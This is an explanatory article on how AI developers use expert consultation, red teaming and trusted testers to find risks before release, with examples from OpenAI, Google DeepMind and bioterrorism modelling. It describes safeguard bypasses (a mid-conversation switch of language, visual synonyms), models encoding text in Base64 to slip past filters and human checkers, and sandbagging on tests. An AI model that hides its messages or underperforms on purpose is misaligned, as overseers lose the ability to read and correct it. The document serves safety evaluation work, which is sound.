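# Expert consultation and trusted-tester programmes for identifying AI risks before release

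## What are expert consultation and trusted-tester programmes?

Expert consultation and trusted-tester programmes are two ways AI developers try to find out, before a release, what harm a new model could do. In expert consultation, the developer asks specialists, such as virologists, network-security engineers or election lawyers, to judge the risks, usually without letting them use the model. In a trusted-tester programme, the developer gives a vetted group of people or organisations early access to the model or product, under agreed conditions, and collects their reports. Several other methods lie between the two.

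The models in question are frontier models, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Outside help is attractive because these models are general-purpose. A single model may draft contracts, write software and explain laboratory procedures, and it can make mistakes or help someone cause harm in each of those fields. A software company is unlikely to employ specialists in all of them. The guide gives fairness, psychological harm and catastrophic risk as examples of the expertise that testing would need.

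The practice is fairly young. OpenAI has had outsiders test its major models since DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

### Finding a risk and measuring it

Risk managers separate finding a risk from working out how large it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk identification, the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". A full description covers the source of the risk, the event that could follow, the causes of that event and its consequences. Analysis comes next, when the developer gathers evidence on likelihood and severity, followed by a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Identification commonly ends in a risk register,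 a running list of risks that should also record the assumptions behind each entry and the method that produced it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it measures only what its designers thought to test. If nobody has imagined that a talking model might start to imitate the person speaking to it, no task will cover imitation, and even a perfect score won't show whether the model does it. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar case at OpenAI, where outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found instances of the model unintentionally answering in a copy of the user's own voice. OpenAI then used the testers' recordings to help build safeguards, along with tests that detect any departure from the model's preset voices.

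Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they have evidence of how it works. In 170 cases (81%), people had both, and the benchmark tested for a known type of harm with prepared triggers, such as sentence templates that expose bias. Another 33 covered risks that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well, for example by generating new variants of a known attack. Five covered problems that other branches of machine learning had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored. Two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

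Almost all benchmarks can test only for harms that a person has already thought of. Yu and colleagues mention rare exceptions, including an approach in which a language model writes the tests and another in which several models interact while researchers watch for herd behaviour.

In practice, the boundary between identifying and analysing risks is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists expert consultation and forecasting as ways to identify risks, but puts red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) under analysis. Ahmad and colleagues, however, put discovering new risks first in their list of red teaming's purposes. Both views are reasonable, since a tester measuring a known weakness may find an unknown one. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that many identification techniques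 extend into the later stages.

### The terms developers use

Much of the vocabulary depends on the idea of a threat model, a stated account of who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help them. Ahmad and colleagues reduce it to a question for testers: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For example, a person with a little laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous organism might fail to get a published procedure to work and ask a chatbot what went wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies and research institutions widely use threat-modelling exercises, together with taxonomies (sorted lists of known harms), to identify risks.

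How much the chatbot matters in this story depends on its uplift, which is the improvement in the person's chance of success compared with using the tools they already had, such as a search engine and a textbook. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with a baseline group, such as people who have only the internet. A model can answer many biology questions correctly and still give little uplift if the amateur could have found the same advice elsewhere or if the advice does not address the step where amateurs get stuck.

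Safeguards are measures meant to keep users from getting harmful answers from a model. They include the model's trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, and account controls. They also make it harder to test what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Developers therefore sometimes prepare a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. Testers use it to see what the model could do if its refusals failed.

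When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. Most of what the public knows about the methods below comes from system cards and developers' own papers.

### The methods side by side

The methods differ mainly in whether the outsiders touch the model and in what they hand back.

| Method | Whom the developer asks | Do they use the model? | When | What it yields |
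|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation and workshops | Domain experts; sometimes users and affected communities | Usually not | From the design stage onwards | Threat models and a list of risks to test |
| Expert probing | Specialists, who try tasks from their own field | Yes, sometimes a helpful-only version | After training, before release | Ratings of how useful the model was, and at which steps |
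| Red teaming | Domain experts, academic groups, people skilled in attacking models, specialist firms | Yes; the version depends on the aim | From early snapshots until after release | Examples of failures, with a judgement of how serious each one is |
| Trusted testers | Vetted people and organisations | Yes, often in a form close to the finished product | Late, before general release or during a gradual launch | Reports of use, misuse and faults under working conditions |
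| Methodology review | External assessors (outside organisations that test models or check a developer's methods) | Not necessarily; they examine methods and results | While the developer's own tests are under way | Recommendations, which the developer adopts or declines |
| Expert elicitation | A panel of domain experts, sometimes with forecasters | Not necessarily | Whenever a decision needs a number | Probabilities or ranges, with the reasons for them |

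Probing and red teaming are easy to confuse, partly because the usage of "red teaming" has changed. In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues used it for nearly all hands-on work by outside experts, including scientists' assessments of how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. A year later OpenAI gave expert probing a separate name and kept "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards. The later usage is clearer because it separates tests of what a model can do, such as a biologist rating its advice, from tests of its safeguards, such as someone trying to trick it into giving forbidden advice. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

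In a methodology review, the least familiar entry in the table, external assessors examine a developer's methods and results instead of repeating its experiments. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain the model to make it dangerous in biology or hacking, so OpenAI retrained it that way itself to see how dangerous it would become. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked external assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the retraining process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

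Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for turning opinions into numbers. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

### Why ask before release?

The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to consult experts and trusted testers before releasing a model, even though real use would soon show what the model does, probably more reliably than a panel could predict it. People understand the safety implications of a new technology best once it is fully developed and in use, but by then they have lost much of their power to shape it. The dilemma is named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) apply it to AI in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Google DeepMind's account of how it tests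 its models.

Both halves of the dilemma apply fairly well to frontier models. The UK government remarked that developers often learn what a model can and cannot do only after millions of people have used it and other companies have built it into their products. Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts whatever depends on the model, which includes those products. The dilemma is more severe for a company that has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall them, than for one that runs the model on its own servers and can still tighten a filter, restrict access or return to an older version.

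Weidinger and colleagues respond by spreading evaluation across a model's whole life. Tests during training give developers the most opportunity to change the model, but they require research into which early signals indicate later harm. Tests after deployment measure harm more accurately and catch unexpected interactions with products and users, but by then developers can change less.

For the same reason, they pair two ways of finding risks. One is foresight, which means anticipating harms before they occur. They think it works best in interdisciplinary teams, whose members understand both what is technically new about a system and how harm arises when people and institutions adopt it. Before launching its Gemini family of models, Google drew on impact assessments of the models in development and on published research that mapped the harms of large generative models. Some foresight work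 involves studying the past, such as the historical reasons why AI systems serve marginalised groups and some regions less well.

The other is monitoring real incidents involving systems already in use. Monitoring shows whether the anticipated harms occur, and in what form, and it reveals harms that nobody anticipated. It can also change what evaluators focus on before a launch. Google DeepMind expected, based on earlier releases, that people would ask its models about medical matters, employment and current affairs, so the evaluators paid particular attention to answers on those subjects. Cohere, another developer, reviews how customers use its models as part of its threat modelling, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

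Identifying AI risks requires both monitoring and foresight. Incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that these may reflect what attracted public attention more than what was likely or severe. Past incidents are also a poor guide to abilities that no earlier model had. Foresight can cover those abilities, but it is guesswork until there is evidence to check it against. Weidinger and colleagues expect later evidence to show that some of today's risks were overestimated and others were underestimated or missed. When nobody outside the company has used a model, monitoring can only provide evidence about its predecessors. The rest has to come from foresight, which expert consultation and early testing are meant to provide.

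### One model from design to release

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron, which will write software, hold spoken conversations and help with laboratory work. Heron cannot be tested before training begins, but the developer can examine the previous model to see how worrying abilities grow with size, as the UK government's guide suggests, and it can consult experts. It interviews a virologist, a fraud investigator and a few network-security engineers, then brings them together for a workshop. The virologist thinks that amateurs fail because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong, and rarely because they lack instructions. This becomes a threat model in the risk register, alongside the investigator's account of a scammer who phones pensioners while imitating someone else's voice. If managers need to decide which threat should get more funding, a panel can estimate the likelihood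 of each through expert elicitation.

During training, the developer saves snapshots of Heron and runs its existing benchmarks on them. It may also give a few red teamers an early snapshot without safeguards and let them explore it freely. Ahmad and colleagues consider such access useful for finding new risks, but note that the results may be obsolete once the model has improved.

After training, the developer prepares a helpful-only version of the model and invites the virologist back to use it. She works through a task from her own field and rates the help she got at each step, which tests the opinion she gave at the workshop. Meanwhile, external assessors review an experiment too costly for them to repeat.

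Red teamers then try to break the safeguards, in a campaign with its own scope, instructions and form of report. One of them finds that Heron drops some of its refusals when a conversation changes language halfway through, a problem that was on nobody's list. The developer records it in the register, fixes it and writes an automated benchmark test, which can check every later version for the same problem with little effort.

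Trusted testers now receive a nearly finished version of Heron. A hospital, a software firm and a newspaper use it for their ordinary work and report what goes wrong. The developer widens access in stages, publishes the system card and opens Heron to everyone.

These steps don't always happen in order, since a trusted tester's discovery can send the developer back to the virologist or back to training. The process also continues after release. Incident reports arrive, some about the voice impersonation that the fraud investigator described and others about problems that no one raised at the workshop. The developer adds them to the register that it will take to the experts when it starts planning Heron's successor.

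## What can experts contribute before anyone uses the model?

A virologist can explain where amateurs get stuck in a laboratory before she has seen a new AI model, though she cannot yet judge how good the model is at virology. Developers use interviews and workshops to turn such knowledge into a threat model.

Google DeepMind still begins its safety work on Gemini with threat modelling. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) lists this step before evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, and says that in-house biologists, security experts and outside partners help the company understand potential threats.

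### From an interview to a test

The expert and the developer first agree on a hypothetical actor with a particular level of skill, budget and motive, because a model that is useless to a professional may greatly help a beginner. The expert then lists the steps this person must complete to cause harm and identifies the step at which most people now fail. The developer asks whether the model would make that step easier. If the answer is yes, or nobody knows, the developer writes a test that imitates the step.

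Take Heron again, the imaginary model that can hold spoken conversations. Its developer asks a fraud investigator about a thief who copies the voice of a small building firm's owner, phones the bookkeeper and asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. They settle on a thief who works alone, has some experience of telephone scams and cannot write software. The investigator's answers might look like this:

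| Step | What stops people now | Could Heron ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a firm and learn who pays its bills | Very little | Hardly; a search engine does as well |
| Get a recording of the owner's voice | Little, if the owner appears in a video online | No |
| Hold a live conversation in that voice | A great deal; the call falls apart when the bookkeeper asks something unexpected | Yes, if it can answer at once in a copied voice |
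| Persuade the bookkeeper to pay | Some firms' rule of ringing the owner back | Perhaps, by suggesting what to say, but not past a call-back |
| Collect the money before the bank recalls it | The need for an account that does not lead back to the thief | No |

The investigator thinks that most thieves fail at the live conversation, and an interview would record only that view. In a workshop, someone who handles disputed payments at a bank might disagree, because she sees many thieves talk a victim into paying and then lose the money because they have nowhere safe to send it. If she is right, a better voice would lead to more attempts, but fewer losses than the investigator fears. The developer writes both opinions into the threat model and looks for figures on how often banks recover such payments.

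The conversation step leads to two tests. Testers could first give a short recording, made with the speaker's consent, to a version of Heron without safeguards and check whether it can talk for five minutes in that voice. If it can, the next test would be an uplift study, in which volunteers playing the thief phone bookkeepers who have agreed to a role-play. Half the volunteers would use Heron, and the rest would use voice-copying software that anyone can already buy. The developer would compare how many bookkeepers in each group approved the payment, having decided in advance how large a difference would worry it.

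The same table helps in choosing safeguards. If Heron can speak only in preset voices, the thief gains nothing at the conversation step, and the developer needs to test whether users can get round the restriction. A good defence outside the model is for the bookkeeper to ring the owner back on a known number, which defeats the scheme however good the voice is.

### A staged model of bioterrorism

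Fraud investigators have many past cases to draw on, but bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, so anyone who models them has to rely more on expert opinion. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, combined case studies and a survey with interviews of specialists in virology, biosafety and national security. Many of the interviewees also commented on drafts of the report.

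He considers a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five, who tries to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to improve their chances. He then divides the people who could afford the equipment by education. By his estimate, about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology, and some 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Because there are so many more graduates, a modest improvement in their chances could matter more than a large improvement in the biologists'.

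Righetti identifies three technical barriers: knowing which virus could cause an epidemic, obtaining materials and working for months without detection, and doing the laboratory work itself. He rates how difficult each barrier is, and separately records how much experts agree and how good the evidence is. He rates the laboratory work as hard, with medium agreement and limited evidence. He rates obtaining materials as a medium barrier, with high agreement and somewhat better evidence.

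The interviews also shaped the model's structure. Many experts told Righetti that no single barrier blocks every attempt and that removing one would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, that together stop most attempts. Righetti therefore considers AI systems that weaken several barriers at once, and he defines each weakening by a test result. For laboratory work, AI help would have to raise the share of graduates who complete a demanding virology procedure by ten percentage points in a randomised trial. For planning, a panel from the national-security community would have to give AI-assisted plans an average score of seven out of nine.

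He then multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the chance that such a person would succeed in the laboratory
- the chance of getting past practical obstacles, including detection
- the chance that the person would want to do this at all
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

The product is the expected number of deaths per year. Doubling one factor doubles it and doubling two quadruples it, so weakening two barriers together increases expected deaths by more than the sum of the separate effects. On Righetti's figures, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% if an AI system passes the laboratory and planning thresholds and nobody adds new safeguards, though his ranges are very wide.

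Righetti estimated how long would-be attackers keep trying. He looked at how long past attackers had prepared, asked experts and forecasters, and compared the answers with how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. He concluded that roughly half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles. Most beginners would therefore stop within a few months, so an AI system would have to help them quickly to change the total risk much. A trial that gave its volunteers a year to practise could easily give a misleading picture of the danger.

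### Harms the developer had not considered

Righetti already knew which threat he wanted to model, but outsiders can also make a developer think about a threat for the first time, sometimes just by asking. Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series that Switzerland started in 2014, assesses how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Its organisers, a Swiss government laboratory and a security research centre at ETH Zurich, choose speakers whose research could affect those treaties. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the invitation often leads speakers to start considering misuse before they arrive.

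In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, was invited to speak about how such AI could be misused. Its researchers and their co-authors later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare the talk, the company took software that normally penalised toxicity in a candidate drug and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of them. They published a warning to their field and recommended measures such as giving outsiders access to models through a controlled interface and teaching computing students about misuse.

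The organisers had supplied a question and a deadline, and the company's own staff, who knew the software, then produced evidence for what had been a vague worry. Brackmann and colleagues conclude from their conferences that scientists' lack of awareness that a project could be misused is often a bigger problem than their intentions. If so, even a short conversation with an arms-control specialist may be worth a developer's time.

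However, the company's experiment showed only that AI eases the design step in a threat model. It did not test how many people would fail later, when they have to make the substance. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug discovery, distinguishes the ease of redirecting such software, which the company demonstrated, from the toxicity of the particular molecules, which nobody tested. Brackmann and colleagues add that an attacker would find it easier to use traditional chemical weapons than to develop new ones. For proteins designed with AI, Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) identifies turning a digital design into a working physical molecule as the largest barrier.

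### Choosing which threats to test first

A developer that consults widely will soon have more threats than it can test. In 2020, researchers at University College London published a way of ranking AI-enabled crimes. According to ZDNet's *Evil AI*, they compiled a list of these crimes from academic papers, news and popular culture, then asked a few dozen experts from universities, the police, defence, government and private companies to discuss them over two days.

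In a university study, experts ranked crimes that could use AI by four criteria: the harm to victims, the criminal's profit, how easily someone could carry out the crime, and how hard it would be to stop. They ranked fake audio and video as the most worrying use of AI for crime or terrorism, according to the university's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The announcement counts 20 crimes over the following 15 years, while the paper has 18 categories.

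The participants worked in five groups and used Q-sorting, a method in which people place items on a grid that has many spaces in the middle and few at the ends. Nobody can call everything urgent, because the urgent end soon fills up. The researchers averaged the groups' ranks and rescaled them so that zero meant average concern on each criterion. In *AI-enabled future crime*, the published study, they combined the four scores as

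min(*a* + *d*, *h* + *p*)

where *a* stands for achievability, *d* for difficulty of defeat, *h* for harm and *p* for profit. The formula takes the smaller of the two sums. Imagine a crime that scores 1.5 for harm and 1 for profit, but −1 for achievability and 0 for difficulty of defeat. Adding all four scores would give 1.5, well above average. The formula compares 2.5 with −1 and returns −1, so the crime drops down the list. A spectacular crime that hardly anyone could commit can't reach the top, and neither can an easy one that does little damage and earns little.

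This seems a sensible rule for a developer with a limited testing budget, but it depends on experts judging achievability correctly, and in 2020 most of the systems they were judging did not exist yet. Later workshops have had more evidence to draw on. According to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, the research project PROBabLE Futures and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute held a workshop on 12 March 2025 about crimes that people were already committing with AI, some of which had caused losses of tens of millions of pounds. Investigators can use such cases to check each step of a threat model against what criminals did.

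### AlphaFold 3 and its 50 experts

Google DeepMind consulted experts about AlphaFold 3 before launching it with its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, in May 2024. The model predicts the shapes of proteins, DNA and other molecules and how they fit together. Biologists use such predictions to study diseases and look for drugs. Some biosecurity specialists worry that AI tools for biology, especially those that design new proteins, could help people make pathogens or toxins more harmful.

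The company began looking into biosecurity in 2020, in the early days of AlphaFold. Griffin, Howard and colleagues report in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that it consulted more than 50 experts on benefits and risks, in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That number covers all of AlphaFold's development, not just the third version. Staff and outside experts also carried out an ethics and safety assessment, which an internal council reviewed. They compared AlphaFold 3 with existing public resources such as the Protein Data Bank, an archive that includes protein structures from viruses and other pathogens.

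Griffin and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 3 is safe to release and brings no "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools. In *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (2024), Kahn reports a slightly different conclusion from John Jumper, who headed the protein structure team. Jumper said the companies had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed any marginal risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. An expert could accept one of these claims and reject the other. A virologist might think the model adds some risk but is worth it, while a security official might think it adds almost none but doubt the benefits.

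The comparison with existing tools can also miss growth in the total risk, because if every new tool is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully report no material increase. Griffin and colleagues seem aware of something like this, since they list evaluating whole suites of biotechnologies, instead of one at a time, as future work.

At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, and the company did not publish the code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) introduced this server as a free tool for non-commercial research. The company also used the server to test screening by blocking a small number of viral protein sequences, hoping to learn how to protect more powerful models later.

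Many scientists objected to the missing code. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists complained that other researchers could not check the paper the journal had published. One of the ten had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The server allowed ten predictions a day and could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, although this ability was one of the paper's central claims. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, and one research group had already started to rebuild the model from the published description.

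The public record gives little support for the idea that the 50 experts advised Google DeepMind to keep AlphaFold 3's code private. In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024) reports finding no statement from the company that gave biosecurity as a reason, although *Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest it. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the company's vice presidents, gave a commercial reason: the company did not want to compromise Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue drug discovery. Johnson contrasts this with AlphaMissense, an earlier model for studying genetic diseases. The company published that model's code and said openly that it was holding back other parts to prevent unsafe uses.

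Within days of the letter, Google DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use, and it did so in November 2024. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* also reports that the company opened the code after the scientists' petition. The publicly known results of the experts' advice were a favourable conclusion and perhaps the small screening trial, though the experts may well have influenced the company in private.

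### Plausible stories and unreported disagreements

Consultation takes little time and effort compared with the alternatives. The laboratory trial in Righetti's threshold would follow volunteers for three months, whereas the London researchers surveyed the whole field of AI-enabled crime with a reading list and a two-day meeting. A developer can also start years before a release, as Google DeepMind did, and ask people from fields in which it has no staff. These are good reasons to consult experts about almost every new model.

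A threat model can be convincing and still be wrong. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen. A scheme with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works about once in 32 attempts, but a reader who has just followed every step may find that hard to believe. Experts can be misled too. Participants at the Spiez conference worried at first that 3D printing would let people make weapons equipment without passing export controls, but by 2022 the technology had not developed as they had feared. They found this out by returning to the subject, and developers could revisit their threat models in the same way. Developers can only assume how much the AI model would contribute to a scenario until somebody tests it.

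Published accounts rarely help outsiders judge how firm the experts' opinions were. Griffin and colleagues describe both sides of the wider debate. Some practitioners fear that chatbots will help attackers find information, while others reply that much of it is already online and has not led to more attacks. Some fear protein-design tools, while others answer that the work is technically complex and simpler methods exist. But Griffin and colleagues do not say how their 50 experts divided on these questions, or whether any of them wanted different conditions for the release, so readers cannot tell whether "no material uplift" was a consensus or the company's summary of mixed views.

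Specialists differ, sometimes enormously. Righetti cites pairs of researchers who used similar models to study nuclear terrorism or laboratory accidents and reached vastly different conclusions. He labels the agreement and evidence for each barrier in a few words. The London researchers charted how much their five groups differed on each crime, but the chart gives no reasons for the differences.

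A developer could add the reasons with little effort. In Heron's case, it would need only two sentences to explain that the fraud investigator expects most thieves to fail during the phone call, while the bank's specialist expects them to fail when they try to collect the money. Readers would then know which figures to ask the banks for.

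## How do domain experts examine an unreleased model?

Once a developer has a threat model, it must test whether its new AI model can carry out the dangerous steps the threat model describes. If a good benchmark exists, staff can run it themselves. If not, they ask specialists to attempt those steps with the AI model. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI gets the most from outside testers when a model has changed quickly, for example when it reasons much better than its predecessor or can now edit pictures or run code. Nobody yet has enough experience with the new ability to design a benchmark for it.

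### Planning a campaign

OpenAI calls a round of testing with a set scope a campaign. Its staff make the first choice of subjects, because they have seen the early test results and have expectations about where the model has improved. They also consider which kinds of content caused problems before and how people will probably use the model.

Each subject comes with a few questions. In medicine and law, testers look for overconfident answers and invented citations. In politics, they ask whether the model could help a campaign decide which voters to target. In the natural sciences, they ask whether it makes risky work faster, cheaper or less dependent on expertise, and what could happen if someone relied on it in areas where it is weak. The outside experts can then add questions or subjects that the staff missed.

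Developers choose experts largely according to the subjects they want tested. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model, and gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and with how the model depicted different groups of people. GPT-4o can hold spoken conversations, so the range of testers' voices mattered too. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a group of more than 100 red teamers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them.

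Testers then receive written instructions that describe the model's known strengths and limits, any existing safeguards, the risks that most concern the developer, and how to report a problem. OpenAI keeps the instructions open-ended when it is looking for unknown risks, but may specify the threat model and the format of the results when it is examining a known risk.

Strict instructions make testers' results easier to compare but make unexpected findings less likely. Heron's developer could ask each red teamer to play the voice-copying thief in 20 conversations, all in English, and count how often the model complied. That would give a clear figure, but nobody following those instructions would have found that Heron stops refusing some requests when a conversation changes language.

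The interface also affects what testers find. Through an API, which lets other software use the model, a tester can send thousands of prompts with a script. The ordinary app shows what a customer would experience. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side. Because a model's answers vary, this helps testers judge whether a single alarming answer is a fluke.

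Finally, testers record what they found, typically the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk rating (often low, medium or high) and the reason for that rating. The developer needs the reason to interpret the rating. Suppose one security engineer rates a piece of Heron's attack code "high" because it ran without errors, and another rates it "low" because it exploits a flaw that software makers fixed years ago. From the ratings alone, the developer might think the engineers disagree about how dangerous the code is, when only the second knew that the flaw had been fixed.

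This work is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues doubt that smaller organisations could do it at scale. It can also harm the testers, who have to think like attackers and may spend days reading or looking at disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent. A clear report of a new attack can also serve as instructions for carrying it out, so developers have to control who reads it.

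### Which version should the experts see?

Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, each of which suits a different purpose.

| Version | What testers can learn from it | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot without safeguards | The first signs of new abilities, in time to influence later training | Hard to use and often less helpful than the finished model; behaves differently from the product; may take extra technical work to provide |
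| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work; which abilities appeared in later training | Does not show how safe the product will be |
| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether filters and other surrounding protections work too | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will meet |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves, including its tools and enforcement | The public already has it |

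A helpful-only model is a better choice for measuring ability than the earliest snapshots, because it has gone through post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions. The earliest snapshots have no safeguards, but they often understate a model's abilities. Without post-training, a model that knows a great deal may still give an expert poor answers.

A model's refusals can hide how much it knows from the experts examining it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, with the same weights as its main model at the time, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model would answer and who could use it. On a test of dangerous biological knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions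 and Rosalind refused 9.4%. Refusals did not count as correct, and Astra scored 63.3% while Rosalind scored 78.3%. An expert who had examined only Astra would have underestimated the knowledge in those weights by at least 15 percentage points.

OpenAI tries to correct for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Rosalind's score to 85.0%. This estimate is cautious because the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

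Refusals also make it hard for outside testers to compare models. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests but did very well on the ones they answered. The answered questions may have been easier, and a tester without access to a helpful-only version has no good way to check.

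Small differences in the set-up can affect scores too. SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae reports that OpenAI later had to lower one of the published scores from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the models it was compared with had not.

To answer some questions, experts need more than a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A biologist who saw only the final answers could mistake sandbagging for a lack of knowledge.

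### What happens to the findings?

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff decide which examples break an existing rule, which Ahmad and colleagues consider one of the harder parts of the work. If no rule applies, the staff have to decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. They may also disagree with the testers about what is acceptable. Some findings have little to do with misuse, such as a model working less well for one group of users than for another.

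OpenAI then tries to turn the most useful examples into automated tests, because it can't afford to bring the experts back for every new version. Its work on DALL-E 3 shows how this is done. Users of DALL-E 3 do not send their words straight to the image generator. A language model first rewrites the request, and it can refuse or remove whatever breaks the rules. Testers who explored the system freely found ways to get misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. For some of these problems, OpenAI proceeded in three steps:

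1. It took the testers' own prompts as seeds, or starting examples.
2. It had GPT-4 write many more prompts like them.
3. It ran the prompts and had GPT-4 check whether the language model had either refused each one or rewritten it sufficiently.

OpenAI thus turned a few people's discoveries into a large test that it could easily repeat. But because GPT-4 both wrote the new prompts and marked the results, a type of request that it did not classify as harmful could be left out of the test and also overlooked in the marking. The human seeds reduce this risk, but only for problems that the testers had already found.

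Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into what looks like a random string of letters and digits. This finding was less obviously harmful, but it prompted OpenAI to test whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it. The ability matters because a filter for forbidden words will not find them in an encoded message, and a person checking a conversation between two models could not read the message.

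DALL-E 2's testers found they could get round the ban on sexually explicit pictures by using visual synonyms, which are innocent words for things that look like the forbidden image. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. For GPT-4o, OpenAI responded to the unintended imitation of users' voices with the safeguards and tests described earlier. Because the testers had such varied voices and accents, OpenAI also used their recordings to check whether the model answered standard benchmark questions equally well for each speaker and whether its refusals stayed the same.

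These cases are good evidence that outside testers find problems a company's staff have missed, and that some findings lead to changes. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because OpenAI chose the examples and a reader would also need to know how many reports it received and how many it set aside.

### Attacking, rating and reviewing

A developer can use the same virologist in several ways, and the right one depends on what the developer does not yet know. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company consulted specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism on its threat model, then employed people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to write and check test questions, and later asked experts to attack the safeguards.

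A developer that doesn't know whether its safeguards will hold needs red teaming. A red teamer succeeds by finding just one prompt that gets a forbidden answer. This standard is sensible because a real attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once. Knowledge of the field helps because a biologist, for example, can disguise a dangerous question as a routine one and judge whether the answer is any good.

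Developers use expert probing to learn how much help a model would give if its safeguards failed. Benchmarks used to answer part of this question, but many are now too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of risky biology. In early 2023 most models scored below human experts, but models now clearly outscore the experts. When every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show whether the latest one is more dangerous than the last. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

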